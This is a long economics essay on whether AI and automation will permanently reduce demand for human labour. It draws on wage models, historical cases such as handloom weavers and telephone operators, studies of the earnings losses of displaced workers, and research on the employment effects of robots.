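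Suppose an economy has one worker and ten units of machinery for every task. When machines can do 80 per cent of the tasks, all the workers move into the remaining 20 per cent, so each of those tasks gets five workers, while each automated task gets 12.5 units of machinery. The output of the human tasks is therefore still scarcer, and wages are high. As automation continues, the workers crowd into fewer tasks and the machinery spreads over more. When machines can do 10 tasks in every 11, each human task gets 11 workers and each automated task gets 11 units of machinery, and a worker is worth no more than a unit of machinery.

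The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to this economy, assuming that tasks are very poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). Output per worker and the wage both start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
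| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by about 85 per cent as machines take over only nine more tasks in every hundred. Automation would look excellent for workers to anyone who saw only its first four fifths. Wages collapse even though some tasks still need people, because at 91 per cent automation there are too many workers for those tasks.

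This example holds the quantity of machinery fixed. In practice, firms build more machines as machines become more useful, and the extra machinery raises wages as long as some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment. With their parameter values, if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year, wages grow by about 2 per cent a year indefinitely. Faster automation raises wage growth up to the point where the share shrinks by 9 per cent a year. Above 18 per cent a year, investment cannot keep up with automation and wages collapse, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

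Korinek and Suh also simulated full automation within 20 years and within 5, a range they took from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, ending at a little over a third of their starting level, while output growth reaches 18 per cent a year. In the 5-year case, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages also collapse in this case, but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough new machinery to make labour scarce again.

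Adding a resource that nobody can produce, such as land or minerals, to the model makes the outlook worse. If a tenth of national income goes to the owners of that resource, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow, because the resource's scarcity holds back investment. These results are not forecasts, since Korinek and Suh chose the speed of automation, but they show that wages can rise for a long time and later collapse.

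### The premises

The argument for a permanent fall needs four claims to hold together:

1. Machines can come to do nearly all the tasks people do, including new ones.
2. They can do them for less than a person needs to live on.
3. The supply of machines can expand quickly.
4. Few buyers will pay extra for work because a person did it.

If all four are true, most people will eventually be unable to live on what they earn from work. Economists have raised serious objections to each.

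### Whether machines can do nearly everything

AI research offers some of the best current evidence on what machines can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, measured how the company's researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks step by step. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. The agents' abilities are also uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished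 models.

These figures cover one company and one kind of work, so they cannot establish a claim about nearly all tasks. But they do weaken Bessen's 2019 expectation that AI would automate only parts of most jobs, because an agent that can finish half a day's research unaided is doing more than part of the job.

New tasks may not protect people for long either. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job mostly recombines old mental operations. Writing instructions for AI systems, for example, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that could already do each of these would quickly learn the occupation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect would then create new work, but little of it would go to people.

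A common objection is that the last few human tasks become bottlenecks. A laboratory whose agents run ten times as many experiments still needs someone to decide which are worth running, and OpenAI staff complained about the agents' research judgement. The table above supports this objection up to a point, because wages peak when people do only about a fifth of the tasks, but the objection fails if machines learn the remaining tasks too.

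In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, one of the two economists behind the task model, assumes that AGI exists and that computing power keeps growing. He argues that machines would then eventually take over all bottleneck work, meaning work that must increase for growth to continue, such as producing energy or food. People can supply only a limited amount of this work, so an economy that left it entirely to them would stop growing. That makes it worthwhile to use computing power for it. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, may stay with people because the economy can grow without more of it.

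Physical work is a harder objection to dismiss. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but takes a machine a great deal of computing, while the reverse is true of arithmetic. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds it to Restrepo's model and finds that people could keep essential physical jobs for a long time. They would keep them for good if computing power stopped growing, or if no amount of it were enough to automate the work. Restrepo argues that computers can direct machinery wherever a job requires it, so a large but finite computing requirement only delays automation. The delay could still outlast the career of anyone now training as a plumber. It is less certain that plumbing would continue to pay well, since many displaced office workers might train for it too.

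### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

Machines that could do every task might still leave some to people, because computing power used for one task is unavailable for another. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this possibility in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* The reasoning is the principle of comparative advantage, which economists usually credit to Ricardo and apply to trade between countries.

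Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 10 reports or answer 20 enquiries, and a person can write 1 report or answer 10 enquiries. The machine is better at both, but only twice as good at enquiries. A person who spends an hour answering enquiries frees half an hour of machine time, enough to write five reports. An employer would therefore pay the person up to the price of that half hour. If a machine hour costs £40, the person can earn up to £20 an hour, and if it costs £4, up to £2. Comparative advantage guarantees that the person has something useful to do, but not that the pay will cover food and rent. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work in 1960, after engines had replaced most of them.

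In Restrepo's model, the same limit applies to the whole economy. A worker's wage cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them in the task where replacing them takes the most computing power. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other valuable uses, but they do not keep up with output, so labour's share of income approaches zero as the economy grows.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because if they earned less, some could set up a zone without AI and produce as before. This result is closer to Korinek and Suh's wage collapse than it sounds. Restrepo's comparison economy has no computing power at all, and wages in Korinek and Suh's model likewise fall to what people would earn with no automation. Much of what people earn today depends on machines, so that wage could be low. People in the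 separate zone would also need land and energy, for which they would have to compete with the AI economy. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

If computing power is scarce enough, the limit on wages could be high for many years. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By that measure, the world's AI computers would match between ten thousand and a million brains, while the world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If capacity doubled every year, matching them all would take about 12 to 18 years. Counting brains probably overstates how much scarce computing power protects workers, because a computer can do a task such as processing an invoice with fewer operations than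 a whole brain performs.

Prices are a more direct guide, and they suggest that capable agents are not yet cheap. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices, and that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. That is about $53 per hour of agent time, although the figure is rough because it divides a median by an average. Most American workers earn less than that per hour. However, an agent may do far more than a person in an hour, or it may fail at the task.

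### How quickly machines could take over

A large supply of machines lowers the pay of people whom machines can replace, but raises the pay of people whose work is still needed alongside them. Restrepo therefore finds that the effect on wages depends largely on what is holding automation back. If firms know how to automate a task but lack the computing power, they automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout the transition. If computing power is plentiful and only know-how is missing, a discovery can let firms automate the last remaining task in an occupation, and pay there drops suddenly.

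Many economists expect adoption to be slow even after a discovery, because firms have to reorganise work and persuade customers and regulators. The pessimists can reply that if machines eventually do everything for less, the final wage will be the same whether they take ten years or fifty. The delay would still matter greatly to a worker of 55, who may reach retirement first. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers substantial gains, but would mean giving up a growing share of output.

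### Work that buyers want from people

People may prefer a human priest or judge even when a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Ricardo similarly argued in 1821 that a landlord who spent his income on servants employed more people than one who spent it on furniture and carriages, so workers had an interest in how the rich spent their money.

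In a rich economy, the preference for human service would not have to be very strong to keep total wages up. Suppose output rises tenfold and people spend a tenth of their income on services they insist on getting from a person. That tenth equals all of today's output, so if it all goes to the workers, total wages are higher than now. If people spend only a hundredth, wages come to a tenth of today's output, perhaps a sixth of what workers currently earn.

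Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive much better machines. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and he asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a concert or a football match, where the audience is partly paying to watch people do something difficult. Restrepo himself thinks live performance and hospitality may remain human. He argues that pay in such work cannot exceed the cost of a machine substitute, but that limit disappears if buyers won't accept a substitute. Nobody knows how much spending would go to work of that kind, and this seems to me the least settled of the four claims.

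### Unemployment, low pay and withdrawal from work

A permanent fall in demand for labour can lower wages without raising unemployment. In Korinek and Suh's model, and in Restrepo's, wages adjust until everyone has work, so they could fall by two thirds while the unemployment rate stayed at zero. A government that tracked only that rate would not detect the fall in demand.

Open unemployment, in which people look for work and cannot find it, requires something that stops pay from falling or keeps workers and jobs apart. Minimum wages and union agreements can stop pay from falling below a set level, and benefits give people a reason to refuse very low offers. Hiring also takes time. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated this last problem with 300 people, 25 firms and fixed wages. In the simulation, AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. They see every vacancy at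 once and normally apply to five firms in each period, while people depend on chance meetings with employers.

When AI costs 70 per cent of the human wage, unemployment in Fofanah's simulation rises by 4.1 percentage points, although firms expand from 250 positions to 312. Firms dismiss about 22 people in each run, and 94 per cent of them eventually find work again, but they compete with AI applicants for every opening while they search. Banning dismissals saves only about 7 of the 12 jobs that people lose, because AI still fills vacancies that would have gone to people. When AI costs as much as a human worker, firms dismiss nobody, but unemployment rises by 9.2 points because firms have less reason to expand. Fofanah invented the parameters to show a mechanism, so the results do not measure the size of the effect in a real economy. Even without AI, the simulated firms have far fewer positions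 than there are people. Wages are also fixed, so the simulation leaves out pay cuts that might get some of the unemployed hired.

Some people stop working because they can afford to, much as Keynes hoped everyone would be able to work less. Others stop because the pay on offer would not cover childcare and the bus fare. When wages fall, which of these happens depends largely on who owns the machines. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the machines, so its total income keeps growing after its wages collapse, whereas a cleaner with no savings would have only the lower wage.

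## The case that the main harm falls on the workers displaced

Total employment can recover while the people who lost their jobs remain worse off. Suppose a factory lays off 1,000 people who earned £30,000 a year, and two years later all of them have jobs again at £22,500. The unemployment rate is back where it started, and there is no technological unemployment in Keynes's sense. Yet each worker still earns £7,500 a year less than before, and a 45-year-old may earn less until retirement. Average wages may even rise if better jobs are opening up for school-leavers.

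People who stress this harm need not take sides on whether demand for human labour will last. They argue that the unemployment rate is the wrong test of whether a technology has hurt workers, since it doesn't take into account what they used to earn. A better test is to follow the same people for years before and after they lose their jobs. Economists can now do that with tax and census records, but for the Industrial Revolution they mostly have to rely on averages.

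### Handloom weavers and the wages of the Industrial Revolution

The cotton handloom weavers of northern England at first gained from machinery. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made yarn cheap, cloth sales grew, and weavers earned good money. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so people crowded into the trade. There were about 240,000 of these weavers in the 1820s, but only about 43,000 in 1850, after power looms had taken over most of the work.

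Handloom weavers' pay fell before their numbers did. Their earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, compared with some 100,000 in 1833. Overcrowding in the occupation and wartime slumps in trade probably lowered pay more at first than the machines did, but the machines then kept it from recovering. Many weavers went on working at home for ever lower piece rates, partly because the mills preferred to hire women and children, so an unemployment count would have missed most of their losses.

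Historians disagree about how far British workers in general shared this experience. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent. Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) had similarly found that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. But Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and Gregory Clark's 2005 series also shows more growth than Feinstein's.

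Much of the dispute is about prices. To turn a money wage into a real one, a historian has to decide how much a family spent on bread, rent and clothing, and what each cost. Allen attributed most of the gap between Clark and Feinstein to their price indexes, and his corrections brought the result back close to Feinstein's. Many surviving records also give a day's pay without the number of days worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoided this problem in *Unreal Wages?* (2019) by using the pay of men hired by the year, and concluded that the usual method underestimates how many days people worked in the industrial period. If so, workers' incomes grew more than their daily wages, but partly because they worked more days.

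Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Technology Trap* (2019), accepts the gloomier figures and argues that the short run can last a working lifetime. He distinguishes technologies that replace workers from those that make them more productive, and thinks early factory machinery mostly replaced them. British governments let the machinery spread and sent troops against the Luddites, the textile workers who broke machines. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on power in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that workers gained later in the nineteenth century because new industries needed more of them and because unions, the vote and factory laws helped them claim a share of the gains.

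The timing fits the argument about institutions only loosely. By Allen's figures, wages began to catch up in the 1840s, but most working men could not vote until 1867 or later, and mass trade unionism came later still. Allen attributes the lag in wages mainly to a shortage of capital, which savings from high profits eventually relieved. War, bad harvests and a fast-growing population also held wages down. The British record is good evidence that average pay can lag behind rising output for decades, but we can't tell from it how much of the lag the machines caused.

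### The telephone operators

A later case allows a much cleaner test. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which dominated the industry, then began installing mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used newspapers and company archives to find out when the change reached 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, got it in March 1939.

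After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working as operators dropped at once by 50 to 80 per cent. Feigenbaum and Gross tracked the women already in the job by linking their census records across ten years, using family trees to follow those who changed their names on marriage. In both cities that had switched and cities that had not, they compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

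Operators in the cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third in the share who stayed in the job. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still had jobs, the change pushed roughly one in ten into a lower-paying occupation. Their occupations paid about 5 per cent less, on average, than those of operators elsewhere. This measure leaves out pay cuts within an occupation. The effects would probably have been larger if so many women had not left work anyway when they married.

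A 1933 survey gives some idea of the first year. Of the 78 displaced operators the US Women's Bureau traced in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had jobs in other industries, and the other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job did not fall. Most of the women who would otherwise have been operators worked in restaurants and offices instead. The youngest were more likely to work in restaurants, which paid less, while those in their early twenties more often became typists and secretaries. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum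 and Gross take as a sign of new work.

The estimate for these later cohorts is imprecise. Their employment changed by 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.43, so a loss as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely but possible. In manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had left demand weak, the job losses seem to have outweighed the new work. Many older operators were worse off ten years later, even though young women's employment rates alone would suggest that the switch did little harm.

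### How much displaced workers lose

Economists first measured such losses in detail among workers whose employers were shrinking for many reasons, including recession and foreign competition. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan 1992, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1993) used Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986. It compared workers who had been with one employer since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986 with workers of similar service who kept their jobs. Some of those who left must have quit or been bad at their jobs, so to limit their effect, the main results cover only firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 per cent from its late-1970s peak.

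Six years after leaving their jobs, the displaced workers earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, in 1987 dollars, a loss equal to 25 per cent of their former pay. The gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. Their earnings had started to fall about three years before they left, and were $1,000 a quarter below the expected level just before they did. A study that compared their later earnings with their pay in the last year before leaving would have found a loss only about half as large.

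Pennsylvania's weak economy explains some of this. But Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the long-term loss would have been only 30 per cent smaller if the whole state had had a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's. They also found that workers who stayed at shrinking firms fell somewhat behind workers elsewhere.

The sample leaves out anyone who went a full calendar year without wages in the state. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in Pennsylvania again, because they had retired, moved away, started a business or failed to find work. The 25 per cent figure therefore misses the people who did worst. The comparison group biases the figure in the other direction, because it contains only people who kept their jobs through 1986. Few workers can count on that, so some of the displaced would probably have lost earnings later anyway.

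Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure the earnings losses of laid-off workers across the United States. They studied men aged 50 or under who had held their job for at least three years and lost it when an employer of 50 or more people cut its workforce by at least 30 per cent. Men laid off in an expansion earned 25 per cent less than expected in the first year and still about 10 per cent less after ten to twenty years. For those laid off in a recession, the loss was 39 per cent in the first year and 15 to 20 per cent after ten to twenty years.

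Davis and von Wachter's NBER paper *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* adds up these losses over twenty years, discounting future losses by 5 per cent a year. By this measure, a steady 10 per cent pay cut for twenty years amounts to about 1.3 years of earnings. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 per cent lost 1.4 years of their former earnings, and men laid off when it was above 8 per cent lost 2.8 years. The average loss was $77,557 in 2000 dollars. Standard models of unemployment, which treat job loss as a fairly short interruption, produce losses less than a quarter as large as those in the data.

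The same machine can therefore do about twice as much harm to the people it replaces if employers introduce it in a slump, when they are also more likely to lay people off. The harm also extends beyond pay. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched Pennsylvania men's work histories to national death records and found higher death rates among the displaced.

Most people who lose a job suffer far less than this. American employers lay off about 9 million people every quarter, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship. Even in 1983, a very bad year, mass layoffs displaced only 5 per cent of the men in the group they studied. Long-serving workers have more to lose, but men with only three to five years in the job also had large and lasting losses.

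### Why pay stays low after people find work

Most displaced workers find jobs again, and *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* reports that their working hours recover quickly. Their lasting loss therefore comes mostly from lower hourly pay. Economists have three main explanations for the lower pay, and all three can apply to the same person.

A worker may have skills that only one employer or industry can use. Someone who has spent fifteen years learning the quirks of one steel mill is worth more there than anywhere else. In Pennsylvania, displaced workers who left manufacturing earned 38 per cent less than expected, while those who found other manufacturing jobs lost about half as much. Workers who returned to exactly the same industry still lost 20 per cent and did no better than those who moved to a different branch of manufacturing, so part of the loss was tied to the particular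 employer.

Displaced workers may earn less afterwards because they have lost a high-paying employer rather than the use of a skill. Some firms pay more than others for the same work, because of a union, high profits or a wish to keep good staff, and a worker who loses a job at such a firm seldom finds another that pays as well. In the United States, lost employer premiums do not appear to explain most of the fall in earnings among displaced workers in general, though they account for about half of it among people laid off by manufacturers.

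Finally, displaced workers may have to move to a lesser occupation. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change in the worker's old occupation. They measured that change by how fast requirements for computer and software skills grew in each occupation's online job advertisements between 2007 and 2017. Workers from the occupations that changed fastest had the largest earnings losses, which Braxton and Taska trace to people who left those occupations.

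This can happen even when technology did not cause the layoff. Suppose a draughtsman loses his job because his employer goes bankrupt. He can still do the work the old way, but the firms now hiring want someone who knows design software he never had to learn. He takes a lower-paid job in a warehouse office, where some of his skills are useful. While he had his old job, his pay did not reflect how much the occupation had changed. The 45 per cent is therefore an estimate of how much technology deepens the losses from layoffs of every kind, not of how many layoffs it causes.

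How well displaced workers' earnings recover depends a great deal on whether they move to more or less skilled work. Neffke and colleagues (2024), whose work Manning and Aguirre (2026) review in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, found that people who moved to more skilled work caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less skilled work never caught up. The cause of the earnings loss also matters for policy, because teaching someone new software cannot restore a wage premium that only the old employer paid.

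### Which workers exposed to AI could adapt

In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), Manning, Aguirre and two researchers from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, tried to work out who would cope worst if they lost their jobs to AI. They started with the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, using an existing score of how many of an occupation's tasks language models could help with. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million in occupations with low capacity. About 86 per cent of the 6.1 million are women.

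The capacity score combines four things about the people in an occupation:

- their typical savings, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles and after subtracting unsecured debts
- how closely their skills match those of other occupations, with growing occupations counting for more
- how densely packed with jobs the places they live in are
- the share of them aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

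Manning and Aguirre put the four items on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and ranked 356 occupations from 0 to 100. A score of 22 means the occupation's average worker is better placed than 22 per cent of American workers. "Low capacity" means the bottom quarter.

| Occupation | AI exposure (%) | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |
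| Information security analysts | 54 | 97 | 179,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |

Secretarial work, which took in many of the young women who could no longer become telephone operators, is now among the most vulnerable occupations. General office clerks and secretaries make up more than two thirds of the 6.1 million, so the total depends heavily on how a few large occupations score. If office clerks scored 26 instead of 22, the total would fall by 2.5 million. In another version of the study, covering 300 occupations, there are only 3.3 million highly exposed workers with low capacity. Manning and Aguirre find these workers in the same kinds of office job in both versions, so the type of work is a safer finding than the number.

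The 26.5 million may also be less secure than they look. The score is a ranking, so about half of all workers would score above average even if everyone stood to lose a third of their pay. Savings are the part of the score most closely linked to AI exposure, but the research that Manning and Aguirre cite shows mainly that savings let people search for longer and keep up their spending. There is little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs. The evidence on whether education protects people is also mixed. In Braga (2018), displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 per cent of their wages, while high-school dropouts lost 3 per cent.

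An occupation's average score also hides large differences among its workers. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco has better prospects than a 56-year-old in the same job who has spent a whole career at a small firm in a small town, yet both get the same score.

The most serious weakness is that the evidence behind the score comes mostly from local layoffs, after which a payroll clerk could look for payroll work at another firm nearby. That option disappears if AI takes over payroll everywhere within a few years. The measure of transferable skills doesn't account for this either, because it treats a similar occupation as an alternative even when AI could do that work too. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that when AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than workers' own characteristics.

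## What industrial robots and computers did to employment

Industrial robots and computers took over work that millions of people did for a living, yet total employment in rich countries kept growing. It might have grown even more without automation, so the growth doesn't rule out job losses. Economists who have estimated the effect of robots on employment have variously found losses, gains and no effect. Robots may well have affected some countries more than others, but the results also depend on whether economists compare firms, towns, industries or countries.

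### Robots in American local labour markets

Most of these studies define an industrial robot as a machine that works without an operator and that firms can reprogram for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. This definition excludes looms and lifts. The studies usually use data from the International Federation of Robotics, which surveys robot suppliers every year. The data show how many robots each industry has in a country, but not which towns the robots are in.

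In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated the effect of robots on employment in 722 American commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. They assumed that each industry has the same number of robots per worker everywhere. Suppose carmakers install 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry installs any. A town with 30 per cent of its workers in carmaking then gets 6 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 5 per cent gets 1. If employment falls further in the first town and nothing else explains the difference, robots are the likely cause.

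Job losses in areas with more robots could have another cause. A carmaker may buy robots because of trouble with its unions or its sales, and that trouble could itself reduce employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American exposure from robot adoption by the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States, since a recession in Detroit would not lead Danish factories to buy robots. The method would still mislead if those industries were shrinking everywhere for some other reason. However, employment trends between 1970 and 1990 were much the same in the areas that later got the most robots as elsewhere, and the results held when Detroit was excluded and when Chinese imports were taken into account.

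The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that an increase of that size in a commuting zone lowered the share of its population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with a zone that got no robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. More than half of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing, in trades such as construction and retail, whose local customers had less to spend. When the researchers extended the period to 2014, the employment loss was about 40 per cent smaller and the wage loss about 40 per cent larger, perhaps because lower pay had brought some of the jobs back.

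### Why a local loss is not a national one

A comparison between towns leaves out whatever affects all of them equally. Suppose a country has six towns, and robots eliminate 600 factory jobs in one of them. The factory's goods get cheaper, so people everywhere have more to spend on other things, which creates 100 jobs in each town. The robot town loses 500 jobs on balance and the other five gain 100 each, so the country has lost no jobs overall. But the comparison shows the robot town doing worse than each of the others by 600 jobs. If cheaper goods had created only 20 jobs per town, the difference would still be 600, but the country would have lost 480 jobs.

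Migration can distort the comparison too. If 100 people lose their jobs in one town and find work in another, employment falls by 100 in the first and rises by 100 in the second, a difference of 200 jobs, although the national total is unchanged. Measuring employment as a share of the population, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did, reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. A local comparison can also miss losses if factories that use robots win customers from factories in all the other towns.

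Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to estimate the national effect from the local ones. They estimated that each extra robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That is about 3.3 jobs per robot and 400,000 jobs in all, whereas scaling up the local estimate without the model gives 756,000. The national figure depends on assumptions, such as that robots cut costs by about 30 per cent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about it than about the local one. Even 756,000 is a modest loss over seventeen years. They estimate that Chinese imports reduced local employment by two and a half times as much as robots did.

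### The same comparison in Germany

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied a similar method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 and found almost no effect on total employment. Each robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs elsewhere, mostly in services that firms buy, such as computing, cleaning and security.

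Neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is clearly different from zero under the more cautious of the two sets of standard errors that Dauth and colleagues report. Some of the gain may also reflect outsourcing. If a carmaker replaces its own cleaners with a contractor's, the statistics show fewer manufacturing jobs and more service jobs, even though the same number of people clean the factory. Comparing regions also cannot measure the national effect, in Germany or in the United States.

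There are still plausible reasons why Germany did better. The gains in services came mainly from robots in car production, and German carmakers export heavily, so they could sell more cars without relying on German buyers. Job losses in manufacturing were concentrated in regions with weaker unions. Many firms kept their workers and moved them to new tasks, often better paid ones, while hiring fewer young people, who started in services instead or, in growing numbers, went to university. Workers whom robots did force out of their plants lost earnings, as displaced workers usually do.

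European results are mixed, so a simple contrast with America goes too far. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) contrasts the American losses with two European studies that found none, one of them the German study. But Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler, in a 2018 study of regions in several EU countries, found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points.

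### Firms, industries and countries

The estimated effect of robots on employment can even change sign when a study counts more of the people affected. Suppose a car-parts maker installs robots, cuts its prices and wins customers from its competitors. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Change in its jobs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The firm with the robots | +20 | +20 |
| Its competitors | −60 | −40 |
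| Shops and builders near the competitors | −20 | −60 |
| Firms elsewhere that gain from cheaper parts | +70 | +10 |

Robots would appear to create jobs in a study of firms, destroy them in a study of the parts industry, and raise employment slightly in a study of the whole country.

Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, describe a 2020 study by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo in which French firms that adopted robots slightly increased their employment. Across whole industries, however, a 20 per cent increase in robots went with about 3.2 per cent less employment. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reports that Spanish adopters also grew at their competitors' expense. Job growth at a firm that buys robots therefore doesn't show what happened to employment in its industry. The French evidence is mixed, since Philippe Aghion and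 colleagues associated robots with job creation for both skilled and unskilled workers.

Graetz and Michaels, in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They calculated that robots raised countries' average growth by about 0.37 percentage points a year without significantly changing total hours worked, though low-skilled workers seem to have lost some hours. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, found that manufacturing industries had added about 2 robots per million hours worked, while industries such as farming, construction and education had added fewer than 0.1. The comparison was therefore largely between factories and workplaces such as farms and schools, which differ from factories in many other ways. When Bekhtiar and colleagues compared only manufacturing industries, the fall in the low-skilled share of work almost disappeared.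 In a later version of their paper, restricting the comparison to manufacturing and mining halved the estimated effect on labour productivity. They didn't test total hours, but the finding that robots had no significant effect on hours came from the same comparison, so it deserves less confidence too.

A broader study tried to add up the losses and gains directly. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used data on 28 industries in 19 countries from 1970 to 2007. Instead of counting robots, they measured total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. On average, productivity growth had these effects on employment:

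- It cut employment by about 0.22 per cent a year in the industries where it occurred.
- It added 0.35 per cent a year through industries that bought from them, as when cheaper steel helps machine makers expand.
- It added 0.05 per cent a year through the industries that supplied them.
- It added 0.30 per cent a year because the country as a whole had more to spend.

The total gain is 0.48 per cent a year, or nearly a fifth over 37 years. The last item is the least reliable, because Autor and Salomons estimated it partly from how employment moves with national output, and output also grows when more people are working. Without it, the total gain would still be 0.18 per cent a year. A more serious limit is that total factor productivity includes every kind of improvement, from better management to better seeds, so the study cannot show that automation itself created jobs. Workers' share of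 income also fell in the industries that became more productive, and they did not regain it elsewhere.

Reviews of the research find little overall effect on employment or wages. *Technology and jobs* (2022) covers 127 studies of technology in general, 75 of which examine net employment, and concludes that technology has not reduced total employment in recent decades. Guarascio and colleagues combined 644 estimates from 33 studies of robots and found an average effect close to zero. The version published in 2025, *Robots vs. workers. Evidence from a meta-analysis*, reports worse results for the United States, for manufacturing and for middle-skilled occupations. *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) found no clear sign of a sizeable effect on wages in 2,586 estimates from 52 studies.

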